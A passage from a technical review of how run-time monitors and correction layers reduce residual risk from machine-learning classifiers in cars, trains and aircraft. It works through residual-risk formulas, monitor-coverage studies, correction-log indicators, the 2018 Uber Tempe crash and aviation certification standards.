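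In an invented example that ignores the shared parts, the operating component fails once in 10,000 hours and $P_1$ is one in 1,000, so undetected failures occur at most once in ten million hours. If an imperfect monitor would raise a needless alarm once in 1,000 hours and $P_2$ is also one in 1,000, needless alarms could occur once in a million hours, ten times as often. They can be more frequent because the monitor can raise one at any time but can miss a failure only when the component fails. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a modest claim about missed failures is very useful, while the claim about needless alarms must be much stronger unless the alarms do little harm or tests show that they are rare.

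A perfect monitor can still do harm if it enforces a bad rule. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data connection had failed, because such rates were considered implausible. The aircraft had stalled, and the roll rates were real. The alarm triggered an automatic reset that blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had followed its rule correctly. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess the rule separately. Because a rule may work well in some situations and badly in others, they judge it by how reliably it identifies the event it is meant to detect, not as perfect or imperfect.

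### Learnt monitors and correction layers

A developer cannot apply the bound for a possibly perfect checker to a learnt monitor. In the experiment by Dario and colleagues, three monitors together missed about half of the runway detector's errors, so an assessor knows that they are imperfect. Even if a learnt monitor made no errors in testing, the developer would have little more basis for using the bound, because there is no complete specification against which to prove the monitor correct.

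The claim that the monitor fails independently of the classifier is also hard to defend. The monitor that Vardal and colleagues propose takes the same inputs as the classifier, so one dirty lens can cause errors in both. The developer has to measure the two together, for example by the residual hazard, one of three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022).

The correction layer of Leino and colleagues has a better claim, because its algorithm has a proof and its code is simple enough to verify. But it can be perfect only at enforcing its constraints, and the class it substitutes may also be wrong. The secondary system at Sizewell B, in contrast, makes the reactor safe by shutting it down.

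### A formula for the residual risk

The following formula is an illustration, not an established standard. It divides the hazardous errors that remain after correction into those that violate no constraint, those whose violation the layer misses, and those that it replaces with another hazardous output:

$$\text{residual risk} = p\,[(1 - c) + cq + c(1 - q)w]$$

- $p$ is the rate of hazardous errors without the layer.
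- $c$ is the share of these errors that violate a constraint.
- $q$ is the chance that the layer misses a violation.
- $w$ is the chance that a corrected output is also hazardous.

Suppose the classifier makes 100 hazardous errors in a million decisions, so $p$ is 0.0001. With $c$ at 0.7, 30 of them violate no constraint. With $q$ at 0.01, the layer misses an average of 0.7 errors among the other 70. It corrects the remaining 69.3, but with $w$ at 0.1, about 6.9 of those are still hazardous. The residual risk is therefore about 37.6 hazardous errors per million decisions, whereas multiplying $p$ by $q$ would give one per million.

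| Version of the layer | Hazardous errors per million decisions |
|---|---|
| No layer | 100 |
| As described | 37.6 |
| Never misses a violation ($q = 0$) | 37.0 |
| Corrected output never hazardous ($w = 0$) | 30.7 |
| Constraints cover 90% of errors ($c = 0.9$) | 19.8 |

Widening the constraints would nearly halve the residual risk here, while making the code flawless would barely reduce it. The published ACAS Xu properties cover so little of the input space that $c$ might be close to zero. If $c$ were 0.01, the layer would remove less than 1% of the hazardous errors.

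The developer can use the probability that the layer is imperfect as a cautious value for $q$, which assumes that an imperfect layer misses every violation. The probability must also allow for measurement errors that make a constraint appear not to apply. The developer has to estimate $c$ and $w$ from the classifier's actual errors, because a proof cannot supply them. If 70 out of 100 hazardous errors in a test violate a constraint, the 95% confidence interval for $c$ is roughly 0.61 to 0.79. Uncertainty in $c$ alone then allows between 30 and 46 hazardous errors per million decisions.

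Needless interventions add further harm. If the layer replaces a harmless output in one decision in 1,000, perhaps because a map is out of date, and 5% of these replacements are hazardous, it adds 50 hazardous outputs per million decisions. This raises the total from 37.6 to 87.6 and removes most of the layer's benefit. With twice as many needless replacements, the total would be 137.6, and the system would be safer without the layer.

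### How further training changes the layer's value

The values of $c$ and $w$ describe one version of the classifier and may change when the developer retrains it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied the same problem for a monitor in a simulated car. They measured its coverage, the share of crashes that it prevents among those that would happen without it. Coverage depends on the kinds of hazard that the controller creates, so they describe as "illusory" the solution of measuring it once and then multiplying the crash rate of each new controller by the share of crashes that the monitor does not prevent.

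Their controller was a neural network that handled the whole driving task, from perception to control of the car. The monitor used lidar, a sensor that the controller did not use, and triggered emergency braking when it detected an imminent collision. The experiment had four steps:

1. They saved the network at several stages of its training, which gave them a series of controllers.
2. Each controller drove the same set of routes without the monitor, in the same traffic and weather, until it crashed or reached its destination. The simulator recorded every action.
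3. They replayed each recorded drive with the monitor switched on. It could raise alerts at any time but could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. They counted earlier alerts as false alarms.
4. They divided the number of crashes that the monitor prevented by the number that had occurred without it.

The replay ensured that the monitor faced the same hazard that had caused the crash. If the monitor could have braked earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car enough to avoid the hazard altogether. The two seconds allow for the car's top speed of 50 km/h, at which it travels about 28 metres in that time. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 16 metres to stop, which leaves the monitor about 0.8 seconds to detect a stationary obstacle.

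Terrosi and colleagues found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. Further training could even make the controller safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe. An invented example shows how this can happen. The monitor prevents 99% of crashes with obstacles straight ahead but only 10% of crashes with vehicles from the side:

| Crashes in the same distance | Before further training | After further training |
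|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead, without the monitor | 90 | 20 |
| Vehicle from the side, without the monitor | 10 | 12 |
| Total without the monitor | 100 | 32 |
| Total with the monitor | 9.9 | 11.0 |
| Coverage | 90% | 66% |

The controller has learnt to avoid most of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, but has become slightly worse at avoiding the others. If side collisions had stayed at 10, the car would have become slightly safer, although coverage would still have fallen, to about 69%. Lower coverage is therefore not dangerous in itself, but it is dangerous to keep using the old figure. A developer who applied 90% coverage to the new controller would expect about three crashes instead of 11.

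The study is meant to prove that such effects exist, and it does not show how common they are in real cars. The controllers were still early in training. The method also leaves out accidents that the monitor causes, such as a rear-end collision after a needless emergency stop. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a better controller could make such accidents more likely if it learns bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely if the monitor did not interrupt them.

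A correction layer has the same problem. Suppose retraining halves the classifier's hazardous errors from 100 to 50 per million decisions, but every error it removes violated a constraint. Only 20 of the remaining 50 violate one, so $c$ drops from 0.7 to 0.4. The residual risk falls from 37.6 to 32.2 per million, but a developer who kept the old $c$ would claim 18.8. The correction theorem still holds after retraining, but the developer has to measure the risk reduction again.

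### Weighting errors by how often they arise

The error rate $p$ also depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine it with measurements of how the classifier behaves in small regions of the input space, or cells. If $\text{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong, the probability of misclassifying a random input is

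$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

They demonstrate the method on points in a square, each with one of two labels:

1. They divide the square into cells small enough for all points in a cell to have the same correct label. The closest points with different labels in their data are about 0.004013 apart, so they use cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 62,500 cells.
2. They estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
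3. They test random points in each cell and record the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. They multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

The estimated error rate is 0.0049. A plain average over the cells gives 0.0030 because it weights every cell equally, although inputs are most common near the boundary between the labels, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. But the error rate on ordinary test data was 0.0180, nearly four times the estimate.

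That gap is a reason for caution, since the method can overlook errors in cells without data. The correct label in such a cell is unknown, so Dong and colleagues use the label that the classifier gives to most of the points they test there. If the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts every answer as correct. Dong and colleagues also assume that the collected data represent actual use, but they acknowledge that this may be false, because developers often balance training data so that rare classes appear as often as common ones.

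The published upper limit of 0.004899, at 97.5% confidence, also looks too low. It is the estimate plus 1.96 times 0.000004, which the paper labels the variance. The paper's formula uses the square root of the variance, which would put the limit at about 0.0088.

Images have far too many cells to test. Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from these, and test only a sample of small neighbourhoods around the images. They also use the result in an assurance case for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine into an accident, links a misclassified object to the vehicle coming too close to it. Developers can use the tree to work out the classifier's maximum acceptable error rate.

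A developer could apply the same sum to a classifier with a run-time layer by counting only the errors that get past the layer in each cell. This would account for dependence between the failures of the classifier and the layer, because both face the same inputs. The pedestrian table at the start of this section is such a calculation with two cells, and it also shows how much the result depends on the profile. If the share of pedestrians who appear at night rises from 10% to 30% in winter, the rate at which both components miss the same pedestrian triples, from 0.000083 to 0.00025, although neither component has changed.

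### An estimate for driverless trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) quantitatively assesses obstacle detection for low-speed freight trains that run without a driver (grade of automation 4, or GoA 4). The assessment starts with single detection channels and combines them in five steps into three modules of two channels each, with a voter that combines the modules' results. It uses statistical methods to estimate the residual risk of misclassification and stochastic model checking to calculate the probability that a mathematical model of the system reaches a hazardous state. The paper concludes that the hazard rate becomes acceptable for specific applications, under assumptions it describes as "not unreasonable".

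One of these assumptions is that the three modules are independent. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each module misses one obstacle in 100, and the train fails to brake only if all three miss the same one. If the modules are independent, this happens once in a million obstacles. But if heavy snow hides one obstacle in 1,000 from all three, the train fails to brake for at least one in 1,000, however good the modules are in clear weather. A sensor that works in snow would help, but a fourth module with the same weakness would not.

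## Keeping the argument valid in operation

An estimate of residual risk applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested, under the test conditions. Both can change after deployment. The fleet may move to new roads, a camera lens may get scratched, or the developer may retrain the network. The run-time layer already checks every output, so a record of its results can provide some of the evidence of such changes.

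### What a correction log can show

Suppose a fleet of cars reads a million road signs a week, and the map lists 20,000 of them as stop signs. The run-time layer requires "stop" to outrank "give way" at those signs. In tests, the classifier broke this rule at one sign in 2,000, so the developer expects about ten corrections a week. Some months later, the log shows 20 corrections a week.

To interpret the increase, the developer has to know how often the rule applied. If the cars now pass 40,000 mapped stop signs a week, the classifier is as good as before and the fleet has simply moved to an area with more of them. If the number is still 20,000, the classifier now breaks the rule twice as often, or the map is wrong more often and the layer is replacing correct readings. The pattern of corrections can help to separate the causes:

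- Corrections at a few junctions, by many cars, suggest an outdated map.
- Corrections by one car, at many junctions, suggest a dirty lens or a damaged camera.
- A jump on the day of a software update suggests a bad update.
- A slow rise across the fleet suggests drift, a gradual change in the inputs, for example as winter brings low sun and dirty signs.

These are only clues, and someone still has to look at a sample of the images.

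A low correction rate is harder to interpret, because weak constraints produce one as easily as a good classifier does. In this invented comparison, two systems have identical logs:

| Per million decisions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous errors by the classifier | 100 | 7,000 |
| Share that violate a constraint | 70% | 1% |
| Corrections in the log | 70 | 70 |
| Hazardous errors that violate no constraint | 30 | 6,930 |

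The developer needs correct answers from outside the layer to tell systems A and B apart. People could label a random sample of the outputs that the layer left alone. In a sample of 1,000, system B would have about seven hazardous errors and system A almost certainly none. A car can also label some of its own images afterwards, since a sign that is hard to read from 60 metres is usually clear from 10.

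An intervention rate of zero may mean the layer has stopped working. If the map fails to load, no condition ever holds, so the layer never intervenes. The developer can spot this by logging how often each condition holds as well as how often the layer intervenes.

### Tying a count to a claim

A count becomes a safety performance indicator when the developer connects it to a claim in the assurance case and sets a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, describe a systematic way to choose what to measure. The developer goes through the finished safety case before deployment and asks, for each element, what could happen in operation that would defeat it. For each answer, the developer defines a monitor, a criterion for judging the measurements, and a trigger. Their example is the object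 detector of a self-driving car:

| Claim at risk | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, across the fleet | 10% above the rate in the test results |
| The tests cover the operating context | Light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images | Images outside the test distribution |
| The test platform represents the real car | Changes to sensors, processors and other parts | Notice of a modification |
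| The detector's development was sound | Software version | A version that nobody has approved |

The 10% margin is possible because the detector in the example comfortably exceeded the requirement in tests. It would still meet the requirement after a rise of that size, but the rise would cast doubt on the test evidence. Missed pedestrians are hard to count, because a car normally has no record of them.

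The trigger also has to allow for chance. If the test rate were two misses per 1,000 miles, an unchanged detector would exceed the 10% margin in about a third of all 1,000-mile stretches, because three misses are enough to exceed it. The developer would have to count misses over a much longer distance.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for the stop-sign rule. The claim is that the classifier breaks the rule at no more than one mapped stop sign in 2,000. At 20,000 such signs a week, this means an average of at most ten corrections. If the corrections occur independently, their weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, and an average of ten produces 21 or more in 0.16% of weeks. A trigger at 21 would therefore cause a false alarm about once in 12 years. If the true average doubled to 20, the trigger would have a 44% chance of firing in any week and a 90% chance of firing within four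 weeks. A lower trigger would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The developer should count each pass of a sign once, however many images the car takes, and should adjust the trigger when the number of mapped signs changes.

A trigger starts an investigation, which may find that the claim still holds. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask the operator to review every branch of the safety case that refers to the trigger. If the operator finds a rebuttal, such as unusual weather that is unlikely to recur, the operator should record it in the case. Otherwise, the operator has to act, for example by lowering the speed limit, avoiding certain areas or grounding the fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with a simplified example and leave its evaluation in operation to future work.

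### When the classifier changes

An update to the detector counts as possible evidence against the case in this scheme, because the evidence may describe software that is no longer running. How much of it the developer has to replace depends on whether it refers to the old network:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof that the correction layer enforces its constraints | Still valid |
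| Check that the constraints never conflict | Still valid |
| Limits on brightness and other image properties | Refit if the training data have changed |
| Confidence threshold from conformal prediction | Recalculate |
| Boxes around the network's internal values | Rebuild |
| List of input regions where the network fails | Recheck every region |
| Share of errors that get past the layer | Measure again |
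| Expected correction rate | Set a new baseline |

The proof about the correction layer still holds when the network changes, because Leino and colleagues' layer treats the network as a black box. But the new network must still output its scores in the form the layer requires. If the developer changes the order of the outputs, so that the first score belongs to "strong left" instead of "clear of conflict", the layer will enforce the wrong rule.

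A confidence threshold depends on the network that produced the confidences. In the earlier conformal example, the threshold was 0.15, the 90th of 99 confidences. A retrained network might have a confidence of only 0.02 in the correct class for the image that gave this value. If the developer kept the old threshold, the sets could omit the correct class more often than the intended one time in ten. The developer can calculate a new threshold from the same 99 labelled images if nobody used them to train or choose the new network.

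Replacing a network with a better one can make the system less safe if the list of failed regions is not updated. Suppose the old ACAS Xu network fails in 170 boxes of the input space, all of them on the list, so the lookup table covers every failure. The new network fails in only 150 boxes, but 30 of these are not on the list. With the old list, the system would rely on the new network in those 30 boxes, where it can give a wrong advisory. Repeating the whole check would take two to three days for the networks that Damour and colleagues checked at fixed speeds.

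The developer can collect some of the new evidence before the new classifier controls anything. In shadow mode, the new classifier runs alongside the old one, but its outputs have no effect on the car. A copy of the run-time layer can log which of those outputs it would have corrected. Because both classifiers receive the same images, a difference between their logs cannot come from the season or the route. Shadow mode provides little evidence about what happens after a wrong output from the new classifier, since the old one still determines where the car goes next.

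### Estimating performance by situation

A single error rate for the whole fleet can hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, published in August 2026, propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, and updating it with data from shadow mode, field use or further tests. The method works as follows:

1. The developer divides the operational design domain into situations, each a combination of conditions such as weather and time of day.
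2. Each observation counts as a success or a failure in its situation. If the system is unsure of the situation, it splits the observation. With an 80% probability of rain, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the rain estimate and 0.2 to the dry one.
3. The method calculates an estimated success rate $E$ and an uncertainty $u$ from the $r$ successes and $s$ failures in each situation.
4. It combines the situations into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurs.

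The formulas in the third step are

$$E = \frac{r + aW}{r + s + W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r + s + W}$$

where $a$ is the rate assumed before any data arrive, here 0.5, and $W$ is the weight of that assumption, here 2. With no data, $E$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 1. As observations accumulate, $u$ shrinks towards zero.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles of operation in eight situations with known failure rates, and their estimates moved towards those rates. They then trained an object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and measured its recall, the share of people that it detected:

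| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is close to the one for clear days, so it doesn't show the problem in fog. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector missed 17 of 22 people. Herd and colleagues treat this as a situation in which recall seems adequate but more tests are necessary, which is too generous. Even with so few observations, a true recall as high as 0.65 is very unlikely if the observations are independent. They may not be, since several of the 22 people could appear in the same image.

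The main weakness for monitoring is that old observations count as much as new ones. Suppose a situation has 10,000 observations with a recall of 0.65, and a fault then lowers the true recall to 0.50. After another 1,000 observations, the estimate is still about 0.64, whereas an estimate from only the latest 1,000 would be about 0.50. Herd and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to discount older data. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, many of which would have hardly any data.

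The correction log alone cannot supply the observations. A correction usually indicates a failure, but uncorrected outputs can also be wrong, as system B showed. The developer therefore still needs labels, which come with BDD100K but not with data from a car on the road. This work does not report any use of CUBICS on a deployed system, and CUBICS covers one component at a time.

### Reopening a claim

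An operator who detects a change has to find the claims it affects. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose storing the links between monitored changes and claims in the assurance case. Each claim that depends on a monitored assumption has an identifier linking it to the monitor's log and an expression for the condition to check. If the condition fails, the software marks the claim as "Reopened" and attaches the log entry. Each claim can also have an estimate of the cost of producing new evidence, which helps the developer decide what to repeat first.

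In the worked ACAS Xu argument, for example, one assumption could be that the error in the measured distance never exceeds 100 feet. A monitor could compare the distance measured by the aircraft's radar with the distance calculated from the position the intruder broadcasts. If the two differ by more than 200 feet, at least one must be wrong by more than 100 feet, so the software reopens the claim that the inputs are trustworthy. A smaller difference does not prove the assumption, because both distances could be wrong in the same direction.

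Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of the framework that operates before deployment, and they leave the run-time monitors to future work. When a developer changes a property in the formal model, their tool repeats the analysis and regenerates the matching part of the argument. A person then adds the connections to the monitors by hand. Their demonstration uses an illustrative example of a robot that patrols a nuclear store.

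A failed assumption does not always make the system unsafe, so Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, work out when each assumption matters. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The assumption that it misses no obstacles matters only while it detects none, and the assumption that it reports no false obstacles matters only while it detects one. Their printed formula swaps these two conditions, so a monitor built from it would check for missed obstacles only after the vehicle had detected one. The connections between monitors and claims therefore need review like any other part of the assurance case.

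### The Tempe crash

None of these methods has a record in service yet, but a fatal crash in 2018 shows what they would have to catch. On the evening of 18 March, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving system had done from its recorded data. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) runs as follows:

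| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
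| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. It tracked her for more than five seconds without recognising that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, but the car did not need a correct classification to stop. If the system had kept her earlier positions when the classification changed, they would have shown her sideways movement.

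At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected the emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back hard braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was designed not to brake fully just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

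Removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed but not prevented the crash. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph if braking had started at once. Uber later raised this second limit to 20, which would have lowered the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. To avoid the crash within these limits, the car had to recognise the danger earlier. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This version kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

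Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking during automated driving, to prevent radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. But it found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

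For a layer that withholds action, the false-alarm rate is therefore not enough evidence. The developer also has to show that the system can still recover after the delay and that the human or automated fallback is ready during it. Uber's fallback was a person who received no warning, and the delay used up most of the time left before the collision. SMIRK's unannounced handover to the driver has a similar weakness.

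Logging could have revealed the underlying fault before the crash. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The share of tracked objects that lost their history while moving towards the car's path would have been a suitable indicator for the claim that the system predicts paths in time to brake. Counting only emergency interventions would have missed cases where the pedestrian cleared the lane before the car arrived.

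After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, kept Volvo's emergency braking active and put a second operator in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. This result is weak evidence of how often the same software would brake needlessly at the 45 mph Uber had allowed in Tempe.

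## What standards and regulators accept

A safety argument also has to convince the regulator that approves the system, such as an aviation authority or a medical regulator. Most of the standards regulators use assume that a component has written requirements that a developer can test it against. A rule-based checker has such requirements but a learnt classifier does not, so a standard can be easy to apply to the run-time layer and very hard to apply to the classifier.

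### Assurance levels in aviation

Civil aviation decides how much evidence a component needs by the worst effect its failure could have. ARP4754A, which Damour and colleagues used for their hybrid ACAS Xu design, assigns a design assurance level (DAL) from A to E. DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software, sets the objectives for each level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
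|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |

Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety, and it has no objectives.

A network can meet the coverage requirement even if it doesn't work. Its code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so processing a single image may execute every statement, whatever the network has learnt. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann et al., 2023) lists coverage, traceability and explainability among the main mismatches between machine learning and the existing standards.

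A safety constraint fits the standard much better. The ACAS Xu rule for an intruder directly ahead joins seven comparisons with "and". At level A, eight tests can show that each comparison affects the result: one in which all seven hold, and seven in which exactly one fails. DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, also allows a proof to replace some tests. A developer could therefore get credit for the correction theorem, provided they connect it to the code.

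ARP4754A allows a developer to divide a function between two independent parts and lower the level of at least one. For a level A function, one part can stay at A while the other drops no lower than C, or both can be at B. For a level B function, the options are B with D, or C with C. For a level C function, two parts at level D are enough. So if a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, the classifier still has to reach level C, even with a level A checker.

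Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown that learnt systems are compatible with conventional methods up to level C for selected applications, and that higher levels need assurance frameworks specific to AI.

### Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for bounding the behaviour of a complex aircraft function at run time. The 2017 edition covers unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft in general. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) explains how the 2017 edition treats a learnt component. The component's output counts as "unassured" even if its inputs are assured, so the standard puts the component in a Simplex arrangement. The monitor in this arrangement is traditional software, certified separately, and the assured fallback may operate with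 restrictions.

The monitor, switch and fallback support the safety claim, and the learnt component has to be good enough that the fallback does not take over all the time. This approach does not help where a conventional monitor cannot recognise the error, such as when a classifier misses a stop sign that is not on the map.

He and Schumann's design for a taxiing aircraft goes further than the standard. It has two networks that estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centreline. In simulation, one was good overall but slightly biased on one side of the line. The other was better on that side but much worse far out on the opposite side. If the active network performs badly, the monitor checks whether another network can do the job before switching to the fallback. He and Schumann treat the result of this check as assurance that the chosen network performs safely.

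Choosing between the two networks' estimates deserves less credit than switching to the fallback. The monitor bases its choice on regions of good performance mapped in simulated taxi runs and on signals from the aircraft, which do not include its true position. If the simulator misses a condition that confuses both networks, the monitor could choose between two wrong estimates. The assured fallback still protects the aircraft if the monitor detects that neither estimate is good enough.

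### EASA's guidance and the rules that follow it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out what it expects of machine learning in a series of concept papers. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (Level 2). Its four building blocks are an analysis of the application's trustworthiness, AI assurance, human factors, and safety risk mitigation. EASA can refer to the paper in an individual certification project but states that it is not "definitive or detailed guidance".

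A run-time layer belongs to the last building block. According to He and Schumann's list of the 2021 version's objectives, the applicant first decides whether the evidence about the network's learning and explainability is sufficient. If it isn't, the applicant must establish a way to mitigate the remaining risk. A run-time layer can therefore compensate for some gaps in this evidence. The applicant must still meet the other objectives, which include labelling the data correctly, testing the trained model on separate data, and providing quantified guarantees of how well it will perform on new inputs.

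Christensen and colleagues argue that their safety nets meet such objectives by construction, because the hybrid matches its specification, the lookup table, at every grid point. They also claim that EASA requires this kind of design, but that claim is their interpretation of guidance that EASA does not regard as definitive.

Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA consulted on Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 from November 2025 to 10 March 2026. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with guidance on how to comply. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), in the trade publication AIN, describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, aimed at AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming. As of late July 2026, the latest entries in EASA's list of consultations included no second AI proposal.

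EASA (2026) has also proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. A run-time layer matters more at that level, because a pilot may not be available to handle the outputs it rejects. Since 2019, a joint group of SAE and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, has been working on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for developing and certifying learnt components. In August 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming, under the name AS6983.

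### Two networks for one runway sign

Dmitriev and colleagues used the division of assurance levels to raise a system from level D to level C, although each network in it meets only level D. The system finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. They consider three versions of it:

| Version | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Shows the pilots which signs it has detected | D |
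| Safety monitor | Warns the crew or brakes, for example if the aircraft crosses a holding position without clearance | C |
| Autonomy | Supplies sign data to an aircraft that taxis by itself | A or B, depending on the aircraft |

They had already built the first version with one network. For the second, they added another network and a monitor that compares the two. Each network has to meet only level D, because the system relies on their agreement. The requirements call for as many differences between them as possible:

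| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which detects signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes locations |
| Layers in the main image-processing part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of the images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks. The requirements also demand different electronic hardware and separate people for verification.

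The monitor checks that both networks report the same kind of sign and that the overlap of their boxes is at least 0.32 of the area they cover together. If so, it passes on the first network's output. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose an overlap threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. On the test images, the average overlap was 0.66, and their fitted curve puts about 2% of cases below the threshold. (They give a standard deviation of 0.54, but the parameters of their curve imply 0.15.) The threshold is lenient, since two boxes of the same size can be offset by half their width and still pass. This may not matter for reading a sign, but a limit chosen for availability does not establish how large an error the aircraft can tolerate.

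The comparison also protects against some errors much better than others. The monitor detects a disagreement if one network reads a holding-position sign as a taxiway sign, but passes the error on if both do. If both miss the sign, there is nothing to compare and the crew gets no warning. Even when only one network misses it, the monitor withholds the output, so the crew learns at best that the system is unavailable. A designer could have the system warn the crew when either network detects a holding-position sign, but this would cause more false alarms.

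The case for level D therefore depends on how rarely the networks fail together. Separate simulators, code and developers are good reasons to expect fewer shared errors, but they do not establish how often the remaining ones will occur. The two sets of images also follow the same written requirements, which specify three airports, four kinds of weather, distances of 10 to 16 metres and four times of day (morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk). Night is not included, so both networks may have been trained without any images of signs at night.

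All the images come from flight simulators, and the study leaves out the camera and its processing because conventional methods can cover them. Before approval, the developer would need to test with a real camera on real taxiways and count how often both networks fail on the same sign. This could take many tests. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) assigns level C to a runway detector, with a failure probability of one in 10,000 per approach. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure.

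The same method does not extend easily to the version that taxis by itself. At levels A and B, every permitted division needs at least one part above level D, so adding a third or fourth level D network would not be enough. A conventional checker could be the higher-level part if the developer can find one that recognises the signs or makes them unnecessary, for example by combining a map of the holding positions with an accurate aircraft position.

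### A filter under US military criteria

Military aircraft in the United States have their own airworthiness criteria, set out in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a neural network that steers a vehicle could meet these criteria with a run-time layer. The layer, an active set invariance filter, passes on safe commands and changes unsafe ones as little as possible, much like the projection layers for numerical outputs.

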